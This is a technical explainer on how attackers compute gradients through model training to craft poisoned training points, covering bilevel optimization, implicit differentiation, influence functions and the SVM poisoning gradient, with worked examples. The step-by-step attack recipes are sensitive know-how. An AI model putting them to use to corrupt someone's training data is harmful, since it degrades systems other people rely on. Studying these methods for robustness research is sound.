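# Differentiating through model training to obtain gradients with respect to training inputs

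## The attacker's problem and the chain rule

Much of the data used to train machine-learning models comes from web pages, users and outside suppliers whom the developer cannot vet. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change how the finished model behaves. Some poisoning is crude, such as flipping labels at random. In a more calculated attack, the attacker optimizes a training example by working out how a small change to it would alter the trained model, then moving it in the direction that helps most. This requires a gradient, the rate at which some measure of the model's behaviour changes as each number in the training input changes. Because the input affects that behaviour through training, the attacker has to differentiate through the training process. The same mathematics has uses outside security. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization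 with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, list data poisoning alongside meta-learning, the tuning of training settings and the search for network architectures.

### Changing a test input and changing a training input

A model has parameters $w$, a list of $p$ numbers that determine its predictions. Training means choosing $w$ to make a loss small. For examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, a typical training loss is

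$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example and the last term, the regularizer, penalizes large parameters.

An attacker who waits until training is over has a fairly easy calculation because the parameters are fixed. To make the model misread an image, the attacker looks for a nearby image $x'$ with a high loss $\ell(w; x', y)$. Computing the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels takes one ordinary backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses to get gradients with respect to the parameters. This attack is called evasion, and $x'$ is called an adversarial example.

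Suppose instead that the attacker changes a pixel in a training image. The learner then minimizes a slightly different loss and arrives at different parameters, which shifts its predictions on every other input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put both attacks into one optimization framework and explain that poisoning attacks are harder to derive because the model changes in this way. A backward pass through the trained model cannot capture this change, because the model contains no information about how its parameters would have differed under other training data.

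### The bilevel problem

Call the training example that the attacker controls the poisoning point, with input $x_c$ and label $y_c$, and write $L(w; x_c)$ for the training loss with that point included. Let $A$ be the attacker's objective, a number computed from the trained model that the attacker wants to raise. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x_c \in \Phi} \; A\big(x_c, w^*(x_c)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(x_c) \in \arg\min_{w} L(w; x_c).$$

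The set $\Phi$ contains the inputs the attacker may use. The attacker's problem is bilevel because the outer maximization depends on the solution to an inner minimization, which gives each candidate $x_c$ its own trained model $w^*(x_c)$. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the learner) then gives its best reply.

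*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) fully specifies the problem for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and turns the sum into a probability. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with features between 0 and 1. The learner minimizes its loss on the clean and poisoned points together, plus the regularizer. The attacker maximizes the loss on the clean points alone, without the regularizer, because that term is part of the defender's training procedure and doesn't measure whether the attack worked. Other versions measure the damage on a separate validation set. In both cases the objectives conflict, because the attacker tries to worsen the model's fit to the same distribution the learner is trying to fit.

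Costa and colleagues also prove that when $\lambda > 0$, their training loss curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount, so it has exactly one minimizer. The rest of the derivation depends on this result, because it makes $w^*(x_c)$ a function of $x_c$, and so it makes sense to ask for its derivative. The training loss of a neural network isn't guaranteed to have a unique minimizer.

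Most treatments hold $\lambda$ and the learner's other hyperparameters fixed while $x_c$ changes. If the defender retunes them on clean data, the poison also affects the trained model by changing which hyperparameters are chosen. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) extends the bilevel problem to include this effect.

### The total gradient

Move the poisoning point by a small amount $\delta$. The trained parameters then move by approximately $\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\delta$. The attacker's objective changes for two reasons: $x_c$ may appear in it directly, and the parameters in it have moved. Adding the two changes and dropping everything smaller than first order gives

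$$\frac{dA}{dx_c} = \nabla_{x_c} A + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w A .$$

This is only the chain rule. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) start from it in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, as do Demontis and colleagues.

- $\nabla_{x_c} A$, the direct term, is the change in the objective when the poisoning point moves and the parameters stay frozen.
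- $\nabla_w A$ tells the attacker which changes in the parameters would do the most damage. It costs one backward pass over the data on which the attacker measures success.
- $\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}$, the parameter response, records how each trained parameter shifts as each coordinate of the poisoning point shifts. With $d$ input coordinates it is a table of $p$ rows and $d$ columns.

As a toy example, suppose a learner fits a single parameter $w$ to ten numbers by minimizing $\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(w - x_i)^2$, so $w^*$ is their average. The average is 3, the true value is 2, and the attacker wants to increase the squared error $A = (w^* - 2)^2$. There is no direct term, because $A$ depends on the numbers only through $w^*$. The gradient of $A$ with respect to $w$ is $2(3-2) = 2$. Moving one of the ten numbers moves the average by a tenth as much, so the response is $1/10$ and the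 total gradient is 0.2. If one number increases by 0.1, retraining gives an average of 3.01 and the squared error rises from 1 to 1.0201, an increase close to the 0.02 predicted by the gradient.

The response is easy to compute in that example because the trained parameter has a formula. Most learners have no such formula, which makes the response the difficult factor. Muñoz-González and colleagues identified this difficulty in 2017, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) identifies it for a quite different learner, a policy trained on altered records of how its environment behaves. The response is also large. Even for a tiny model, a logistic regression that sorts 28 by 28 pixel images into ten classes, it is a table of about 6.2 million entries, one for each pairing of the 7,850 parameters with the 784 inputs. But the attacker needs only the product of the table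 with one vector, $\nabla_w A$, and practical methods compute this product without writing out the table.

### Why the direct term usually vanishes

In a parametric model, such as logistic regression or a neural network of fixed architecture, predictions depend on the training set only through the learned parameters. The loss on held-out data therefore depends on $x_c$ only through $w^*$, so the direct term is zero and the whole gradient comes from the term through $w^*$. An attacker who naively alternates gradient steps for the learner and the poison omits that term and, as Lu and colleagues point out, gets a zero gradient for the poison and makes no progress.

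Kernel machines behave differently. A kernel is a function $K$ that scores the similarity of two inputs, and a support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel predicts by comparing the new input with stored training points:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b .$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_j$ and the offset $b$. If the poisoning point $x_c$ has a non-zero weight, it also appears in the prediction formula through $K(x_c, x)$, which changes as the point moves even if the weights and offset are held fixed. The gradient derived in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) therefore has a term for the change in kernel values as well as terms for the changes in $\alpha$ and $b$.

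The split between the direct term and the response depends partly on what we call the parameters. With a linear kernel, we can collapse the sum into a single weight vector. If we treat that vector as the parameters, the direct term becomes part of the response, and the total stays the same. The common Gaussian kernel has no such finite weight vector, so the direct term remains.

If $A$ includes a penalty for conspicuous changes to the data, it also depends directly on $x_c$, regardless of the model. The objective in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* includes such a penalty, which compares the altered environment with the real one.

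### The price of trial and error

An attacker could try to estimate the gradient without calculus, using the method of finite differences. The attacker would change one coordinate of $x_c$ by a small $h$, retrain the model, and divide the resulting change in $A$ by $h$. This requires only the ability to train the model.

But each coordinate needs its own retraining. For a 28 by 28 image, one gradient takes 785 training runs: 784 for the coordinates and one for the unaltered starting point. Gradient ascent needs a new gradient at every step, and Demontis and colleagues typically needed about a hundred steps for their attacks to converge, so placing one poisoning point this way would take about 78,500 runs. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so each gradient would take 150,529 runs. The estimated gradient is also less accurate, because training stops a little short of the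 exact minimum and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies the resulting error.

Exhaustive search is feasible only in very low dimension. Biggio and colleagues did it once, for illustration, on artificial data with two features. They trained an SVM for each position of the poisoning point in a square and mapped the resulting error. The map shows gradient ascent reaching a good local maximum. Such a map is not feasible for their digit images, which have 784 features. Muñoz-González and colleagues reject black-box optimization of the bilevel problem as too demanding for the same reason.

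### Goals, knowledge and limits

In the formula for the total gradient, $A$ depends on the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise error in general, so $A$ is the loss on a broad sample of clean data. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen test inputs and leave the rest unaffected. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write the targeted objective as a sum of two losses to minimize, one on ordinary validation data and one on the targets with the attacker's desired labels. The attacker maximizes $A$, so here $A$ is the negative of that sum. Some authors instead say "targeted" when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as 8s read as 3s. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this an error-specific attack and keep it separate from the question of whose inputs are affected. Backdoor attacks form another category, since they also require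 the attacker to place a trigger pattern in the test input.

An attacker needs some knowledge of the target system to compute any of the factors. In the full-knowledge setting (also called "perfect knowledge" or "white-box"), the attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption as a worst-case analysis. Lu and colleagues use "perfect knowledge" more narrowly, for attackers who can also see the test data, and place the attacks of Biggio and of Muñoz-González in a weaker category.

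An attacker with partial knowledge trains a surrogate for the victim's model, using similar data or a different learning algorithm. The attacker then computes the gradient on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting poison also works on the victim's model. Demontis and colleagues show that, to first order and for a change of fixed Euclidean length, the surrogate attack achieves a fraction of the full-knowledge increase in loss equal to the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. This approximation assumes small changes or a nearly linear loss, so it helps predict which surrogates will work but does not guarantee that they will.

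Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both. Gradient methods for classifiers usually choose the label $y_c$ at the start and keep it fixed, because a class label is discrete and has no derivative. The label need not be correct. Biggio and colleagues, for example, begin by copying a point from one class and giving it the label of the other. In regression the label is continuous, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) optimizes it jointly with the input.

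The set $\Phi$ holds the remaining limits. It may confine each pixel to its valid range, or keep the altered input within a small distance of the original. In a clean-label attack the change must be slight enough that a human checker would still assign the original label. Malware has to go on working as malware. After each gradient step the attacker moves the point back to the nearest permitted one and retrains:

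$$x_c \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\!\left(x_c + \eta \, \frac{dA}{dx_c}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Phi$ the operation of moving back. There is normally a cap on the number of poisoned points as well. Lu and colleagues consider adding new points more realistic than editing existing ones, which presupposes a break-in to the defender's database. Cinà and colleagues are similarly doubtful about attacks that make tiny changes to a large share of the training set, because few attackers control that much of it.

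### Two ways to the parameter response

Implicit differentiation computes the response from the condition that the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero at a minimum. The gradient must stay zero as $x_c$ moves, which determines how $w^*$ moves. This method requires training to reach a minimum. Unrolled differentiation treats training as a long sequence of parameter updates and applies the chain rule through them one by one. It can work with a run that stopped early, but it needs access to the steps of that run. Liao and colleagues count a further family, value-function methods, which rewrite the two levels as one constrained problem. These methods avoid the response but add variables and constraints.

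## How fitted parameters respond to a change in one training point

Most of the mathematics of implicit differentiation was developed long before anyone used it for poisoning. Statisticians used it to measure how far one observation can shift an estimate, and machine-learning researchers later used it to tune training settings by gradient descent instead of trial and error. Both groups differentiated the solution of a fitting problem with respect to one of its inputs, as a poisoning attacker must.

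### Influence curves and hyperparameter gradients

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. Write $T(F)$ for the estimate that a distribution $F$ produces, and $\delta_x$ for the distribution with all its mass at the point $x$. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data to $x$ changes the estimate at the rate

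$$IC(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hampel used this derivative to study local robustness, or how stable an estimate is when the data depart slightly from the assumed model. For an average, the derivative at a point $x$ is $x$ minus the average. This is unbounded, so one extreme observation can shift the estimate arbitrarily far. The derivative is bounded for a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging.

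Hampel varied the weight at a fixed position, whereas an attacker keeps a training example's weight fixed and changes its position. The attacker therefore needs the slope of the influence curve, multiplied by the example's share of the data. When the learner fits an average, the slope is 1 and one number among ten has a share of 1/10, so the response is 1/10, as found earlier.

Regression analysts had a more practical worry. As Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, explain, a few cases can dominate a least-squares fit, which may then reflect their oddities more than the overall relationship. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, had already proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to the estimate. The book by Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and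 Influence in Regression*, brought these diagnostics together with the influence curve. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, credit the 1982 work with the formula that machine learning later took over. If an example $(x, y)$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss, the fitted parameters move at the rate

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(w^*; x, y),$$

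where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.

Cook (1986) thought Hampel's influence curve might hinder such diagnostics more than help them, because it requires a suitable function of the unknown distribution behind the data. The attacker's derivation avoids this difficulty because it uses only the loss on the training set.

The same derivative entered machine learning through work on hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. In *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, Bengio (2000) differentiated a model-selection criterion with respect to several hyperparameters to tune them together. For quadratic training losses, he backpropagated through a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of solving linear systems. For the general case, he used the implicit function theorem, which gave a formula involving second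 derivatives of the training loss. Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, traces the approach to work by Larsen and colleagues in 1996 on regularizing neural networks.

By 2008, Do, Foo and Ng had turned the formula into a practical algorithm in *Efficient multiple hyperparameter learning for log-linear models*. The algorithm chooses a separate regularization strength for each group of features in models that label sequences or predict structures. One task, predicting how RNA molecules fold, had 15 such groups. Trying every combination of ten values per group would have taken $10^{15}$ training runs, so they computed the gradient of the loss on held-out data with respect to all 15 strengths together. An attacker can reuse this calculation almost unchanged by differentiating with respect to a poisoning input instead of the regularization strengths, then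 adjusting that input to raise the held-out loss rather than lower it.

### Deriving the response

The derivation starts from the condition that holds at the minimum of the training loss:

$$\nabla_w L\big(w^*(x_c);\, x_c\big) = 0.$$

Because this holds for every $x_c$, the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $x_c$ must vanish. That derivative has two parts, because $x_c$ appears in the loss directly and also moves $w^*$. By the chain rule,

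$$H\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c} + M = 0, \qquad H = \nabla_w^2 L, \qquad M = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_w L,$$

with both matrices evaluated at $w^*$. The mixed derivative $M$ has $p$ rows and $d$ columns, one row per parameter and one column per input coordinate. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ gives the parameter response:

$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1} M.$$

Putting this into the total gradient, and using the symmetry of $H$, gives the attacker's formula:

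$$\frac{dA}{dx_c} = \nabla_{x_c} A - M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_w A.$$

At the minimum, the parameters are like a weight hanging at rest from springs, because the pulls of all the training examples and the regularizer cancel. Moving the poisoning point by $\delta$ adds a small force $M\delta$, and the parameters shift until the springs, whose stiffness is $H$, balance it. The parameters hardly move in directions where the training loss curves steeply.

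Only one term of the training loss contains $x_c$, so $M$ depends on the data only through the poisoning point and the fitted parameters. The Hessian $H$ sums the curvature of every example's loss, so doubling the clean data roughly doubles $H$ and roughly halves the response. A single point therefore has less effect on a larger training set.

The same derivation gives the older formula for a change in an example's weight. If the weight $\varepsilon$ varies instead of the example's position, the derivative of $\nabla_w L$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $\nabla_w \ell(w^*; x, y)$, and this vector replaces $M$.

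### What the implicit function theorem requires

The derivation assumed that $w^*$ is a differentiable function of $x_c$. The implicit function theorem supplies that assumption under three conditions:

- $\nabla_w L$ is continuously differentiable in both the parameters and the poisoning input. In particular, the training loss has continuous second derivatives over the parameters.
- The parameters satisfy $\nabla_w L = 0$ exactly.
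- The Hessian at that point is invertible.

The theorem guarantees that, for every $x_c$ in some neighbourhood of the starting value, exactly one solution of $\nabla_w L = 0$ lies near $w^*$, and that this solution is a smooth function of $x_c$ with the derivative given above. The guarantee is local, and the theorem does not specify how large the neighbourhood is.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, concede that the smoothness and invertibility conditions may look restrictive. But they point out that attackers have used the formula successfully on well-known linear classifiers, including logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, though the latter's usual loss is not differentiable at one point.

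The Hessian is not invertible when the parameters can move without changing the loss. For example, if a regression without a regularizer has two identical features, only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many minimizers and the fitted parameters have no unique response to a change in a training point. If the loss is convex, adding the regularizer $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian at least $2\lambda$, so it is invertible. Neural networks often have singular or nearly singular Hessians.

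The zero-gradient condition must also pick out the model that training produces. Pedregosa notes that it does when every stationary point is a global minimum, as in convex problems. His analysis requires an invertible Hessian only at the solutions, so in principle it can cover some non-convex losses. For those losses, though, the formula tracks one minimum as the data change, while retraining from scratch may reach another.

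The attacker's objective $A$ must also be smooth. The number of misclassified examples is a poor choice because it stays constant under most small parameter changes and then jumps. Pedregosa had the same problem when tuning logistic regression and replaced the error count on held-out data with the logistic loss, which is also a common substitute in poisoning.

### A regression worked by hand

A one-parameter regression is small enough to check the formula by refitting. The learner fits $y = wx$ by least squares with a penalty $w^2/2$. In the clean data the sum of $x^2$ is 8 and the sum of $xy$ is 8, so without the penalty or the poison the slope would be exactly 1. The attacker adds a point with $x_c = 1$ and $y_c = -1$. The training loss is

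$$L(w; x_c) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \tfrac12 (y_c - w x_c)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2 ,$$

and its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$\nabla_w L = w\,(8 + x_c^2 + 1) - (8 + x_c y_c).$$

At $x_c = 1$ this equals $10w - 7$, which vanishes at $w^* = 0.7$. The Hessian is the derivative of $\nabla_w L$ with respect to $w$, which is 10. The mixed derivative is its derivative with respect to $x_c$:

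$$M = 2 w^* x_c - y_c = 1.4 + 1 = 2.4.$$

The response is therefore $-2.4/10 = -0.24$. If the attacker moves $x_c$ from 1 to 1.1, the formula predicts a slope of $0.7 - 0.024 = 0.676$. Refitting gives $6.9/10.21$, or about 0.6758.

Let the attacker's objective be $A = (w-1)^2/2$, which grows as the slope moves away from 1. For these data, $A$ is one eighth of the excess loss on the clean points, where the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The derivative of $A$ with respect to $w$ at $w^* = 0.7$ is $-0.3$, and $A$ depends on $x_c$ only through $w$, so the attacker's gradient is $(-0.3)(-0.24) = 0.072$. Increasing $x_c$ by 0.1 should therefore raise $A$ by 0.0072. After refitting, $A$ rises from 0.045 to about 0.05255, an increase of about 0.00755. The difference comes from the higher-order terms that the gradient leaves out.

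The straight-line prediction is accurate only for small moves of the training point. At $x_c = 5$ it gives a slope of $-0.26$, while the refitted slope is about $+0.09$. Past $x_c \approx 16.5$ the response changes sign, and moving the point further out raises the slope back towards zero. This is why an attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

In the same example, the weighting formula gives an estimate of the effect of removing the poisoning point. The gradient of that point's loss at $w^*$ is 1.7, and removing the point changes its weight by $-1$, so the first-order estimate is that the slope rises by $1.7/10 = 0.17$. The true rise, from 0.7 to $8/9$, is about 0.189. This estimate is worse than the one for moving the point by a tenth because removing a whole example is a larger change.

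With several features, the mixed derivative for squared error is

$$M = x_c w^{*\top} + (w^{*\top} x_c - y_c)\, I .$$

The first term comes from the change in the point's prediction error when $x_c$ moves, and the second from the change in the direction in which that error pulls the parameters. In one dimension they sum to $2w^*x_c - y_c$, as above.

### Replacing the inverse with one linear system

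For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. For their models, Do and colleagues estimate that computing it takes about $p$ gradient evaluations. Inverting it by standard methods takes time proportional to $p^3$. The 7,850-parameter digit classifier from the previous section has a Hessian of about 62 million entries, which fits in a laptop's memory. With a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, or 8 terabytes in double precision, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations.

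Computing the full response without the inverse helps only partly. It means solving $H\,\partial w^*/\partial x_c = -M$ one column at a time, so a 784-pixel image requires 784 linear systems. But since the attacker needs only $M^\top H^{-1} \nabla_w A$, the multiplication can start from the right:

1. Train the model to its minimum $w^*$.
2. Compute $\nabla_w A$ there.
3. Solve $Hv = \nabla_w A$ for the vector $v$.
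4. Compute $M^\top v$ and subtract it from the direct term $\nabla_{x_c}A$.

This requires solving only one linear system, however many coordinates the input has. Do and colleagues used the reordering to solve a single system instead of one per hyperparameter, and Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the same step for poisoning. In the regression above, $v = -0.3/10 = -0.03$ and $M^\top v = -0.072$. Negating this gives the same gradient as before, 0.072.

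The vector $v$ depends on the attacker's objective and the trained model, but not on which input the gradient is taken with respect to. An attacker with fifty poisoning points in the training set can therefore solve for $v$ once and get all fifty gradients by computing one mixed product for each point. After moving the points and retraining the model, the attacker has to compute $v$ again.

The conjugate gradient method solves $Hv = b$ without forming the Hessian $H$. It uses $H$ only in Hessian-vector products, one per step. Solving the system is equivalent to minimizing the convex quadratic $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - b^\top v$. The method starts from a guess, usually zero, and computes the residual $b - Hv$. It then moves to the lowest point along a search direction and picks the next direction so that the new step does not undo the earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it finishes within $p$ steps,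 but in practice users stop it much sooner.

That product is cheap because $Hz$ is just the rate at which the training gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $z$:

$$Hz = \lim_{h\to 0}\frac{\nabla_w L(w^* + hz;\, x_c) - \nabla_w L(w^*;\, x_c)}{h}.$$

With a small fixed $h$, two gradient evaluations give an approximation, and the computer never stores more than a few vectors of length $p$. The mixed product works in the same way, with the gradient taken over the poisoning input:

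$$M^\top v = \lim_{h\to 0}\frac{\nabla_{x_c} L(w^* + hv;\, x_c) - \nabla_{x_c} L(w^*;\, x_c)}{h}.$$

In the worked regression, $\nabla_{x_c}L$ is $w + w^2$ at $x_c = 1$. A step of $h = 0.1$ changes $w$ from 0.7 to 0.697 and gives a difference quotient of about $-0.0719$, close to the exact value of $-0.072$.

These finite differences need no retraining, unlike those in the previous section, but they lose some accuracy because the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Do and colleagues list two alternatives that are more exact. One avoids the subtraction by evaluating the gradient at a parameter vector with a small imaginary part. The other applies the rules of differentiation to the gradient code and gives the product analytically. Simple finite differences were accurate enough for their experiments.

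They needed roughly 50 to 100 conjugate gradient steps per hyperparameter gradient, which took about as much computation as training the model once. The number of steps depends on the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, and shrinks more slowly when the condition number is larger. By the standard worst-case bound, cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most 38 steps at a condition number of 100 and about 380 at 10,000. Stronger regularization raises the smallest eigenvalue, so the solve needs fewer steps.

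*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* also applies the implicit function theorem, but to much larger networks, with millions of weights and millions of hyperparameters. It uses rougher approximations to the inverse Hessian that take little compute. In one experiment, the hyperparameters were the weights of a second network that produced altered training examples. This problem is similar in form to the attacker's, although the aim was to improve validation performance.

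### When training stops short of the minimum

Numerical training never reaches the exact minimum. If it stops at some $\hat w$ instead of $w^*$, the equation $\nabla_w L = 0$, from which the whole derivation started, is false there. The computer can still evaluate $H$, $M$ and $\nabla_w A$ at $\hat w$ and combine them, but the result is no longer the gradient. In the worked regression, with the poisoning point at 1, stopping at different places has these effects:

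| Slope where training stops | Mixed derivative | Computed gradient of $A$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the minimum) | 2.40 | 0.0720 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 2.42 | 0.0702 | −0.0018 |
| 0.75 | 2.50 | 0.0625 | −0.0095 |
| 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.0520 | −0.0200 |
| 1.10 | 3.20 | −0.0320 | −0.1040 |

Near the minimum, the error is roughly proportional to the distance from it. In the last row the gradient has the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed it would move the poisoning point in the direction that helps the learner.

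Pedregosa proved that this proportionality holds in general under his smoothness and invertibility conditions. If the parameters lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum and the approximate solution $v$ leaves a residual of size at most $\varepsilon$ in the linear system, then for small enough $\varepsilon$ the error in the final gradient is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. In the proof, $H$, $M$ and $\nabla_w A$ are each off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, because they are evaluated at the approximate parameters instead of at the minimum. The errors in $H$ and $\nabla_w A$ pass through the inverse Hessian into $v$, which also has an error from stopping the linear solver early.

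The constant can be large. It contains the size of the inverse Hessian, which for a convex problem is one over the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 0.001, a residual of only 0.01 in the linear system can hide an error of 10 in $v$. The distance to the minimum is also hard to judge from the training gradient. For a loss whose curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, Pedregosa uses the bound

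$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla_w L(\hat w) \rVert}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.001$, a training gradient of norm 0.001 guarantees only that the parameters are within a distance of 1 from the optimum. Weakly regularized models must therefore be trained until the training gradient is much smaller before the formula is reliable.

The theorem also allows early gradients to be crude, provided later ones improve. Pedregosa showed that gradient descent on the hyperparameters still converges to a stationary point if the tolerances have a finite sum, as they do when the tolerance at step $k$ is $0.1/k^2$. He compared such schedules with near-exact computation, at a tolerance of $10^{-12}$, on two text-classification tasks and a set of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. The looser schedules converged faster because each step took less computation, although the $0.1/k^2$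 schedule made progress oscillate on two of the tasks.

Most of these tests involved one or two hyperparameters, but one on digit images had 1,440, which is closer to the number of pixels an attacker would adjust. In that test, the method was clearly better than the alternatives at lowering the loss it was optimizing, but the loss on a third set of images rose. An attacker who tunes hundreds of pixels against a small sample of clean data could overfit in the same way, so that the damage doesn't carry over to other inputs.

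*Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) extends the error bound to some losses with kinks and likewise concludes that training need not reach high precision. It also cautions that most software stops when an estimate of the remaining excess loss is small, which doesn't directly control the distance to the minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues, however, warned that loose stopping rules can leave the attacker's gradient too imprecise, and judged that training a neural network accurately enough for this method would take too much computation. The two views are compatible because the favourable results assume an invertible Hessian and a model already close to its minimum.

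If the model is badly undertrained, solving the linear system more accurately won't make the formula reliable. Zhu and Cangelosi note that away from a minimum the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, and the standard conjugate gradient method assumes it has none. Even an exact solution would leave a mismatch, because the formula describes how a minimum moves when the data change, while the victim deploys the parameters at which training stopped.

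## Attacks on convex learners, from 2012

Convex learners avoid most of the difficulties with the implicit formula. Standard software can train them almost to the exact minimum, and a regularizer usually makes that minimum unique. The remaining problem is smoothness, because the SVM has a kink in its loss and the LASSO, a regression method described below, has one in its regularizer. Attackers can still differentiate both, but only while no training point or coefficient crosses a kink.

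### The response of a support vector machine

Earlier poisoning research had targeted systems such as anomaly detectors and spam filters. Biggio and colleagues took on the SVM, which chooses its prediction function $f$ by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with some margin to spare. A large $C$ means weak regularization. Training gives each example a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and these are the weights in the kernel formula for $f$ given earlier. The training points fall into three sets:

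- Reserve points have $y_i f(x_i) > 1$ and $\alpha_i = 0$. They lie safely on the correct side, and removing one would leave the classifier as it was.
- Margin points have $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ and a weight strictly between 0 and $C$.
- Error points have $y_i f(x_i) < 1$ and $\alpha_i = C$. They lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

Write $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. The optimality conditions then concern the quantity

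$$g_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1,$$

which is positive for reserve points, zero for margin points and negative for error points, together with the balance condition $\sum_j y_j\alpha_j = 0$.

Now move the poisoning point $x_c$ slightly, and suppose that every point stays in its set. The reserve weights remain at 0 and the error weights at $C$, so only the margin weights $\alpha_s$ and the offset $b$ can adjust. They must keep $g_i = 0$ at every margin point and preserve the balance. Differentiating these equations with respect to one coordinate of $x_c$ gives

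$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \partial b \\ \partial \alpha_s \end{pmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} \end{pmatrix},$$

where the subscript $s$ picks out the margin points. The system has the same form as the general one, with the matrix on the left in place of the Hessian and the vector on the right in place of the mixed derivative. It has only one row per margin point plus one for the offset. The matrix is also the same for every coordinate of $x_c$, so the attacker needs to invert it only once per step.

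The attacker's objective $A$ is the hinge loss on a validation set, to which a validation point $k$ contributes $-g_k$ if $g_k$ is negative and nothing otherwise. Solving the system and substituting the result gives

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_c} = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\, g_k<0} \left( R_k\, \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} \right),$$

$$R_k = -\tfrac{1}{\zeta}\Big( Q_{ks}\big(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - u u^\top\big) + y_k u^\top \Big), \qquad u = Q_{ss}^{-1}y_s, \quad \zeta = y_s^\top u .$$

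The term with $R_k$ is the poisoning point's effect through the retrained weights and offset. The other term is its direct effect, which arises because the point appears in the prediction formula. The published equation omits the leading minus sign that the definition of $A$ requires.

The kernel affects this gradient through $Q$ and through the derivative of $K(x_i, x_c)$ with respect to $x_c$. For a linear kernel, that derivative is $x_i$. For the Gaussian kernel $K = e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_c\rVert^2/2}$, it is $\gamma K(x_i,x_c)(x_i - x_c)$, which approaches zero as the points move far apart. An attacker can therefore adjust the pixels of an image directly, even when the SVM is non-linear. Earlier methods for non-linear kernels could only build a point in the kernel's feature space, which the attacker had no practical way to turn into an actual input.

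### Where the gradient breaks down

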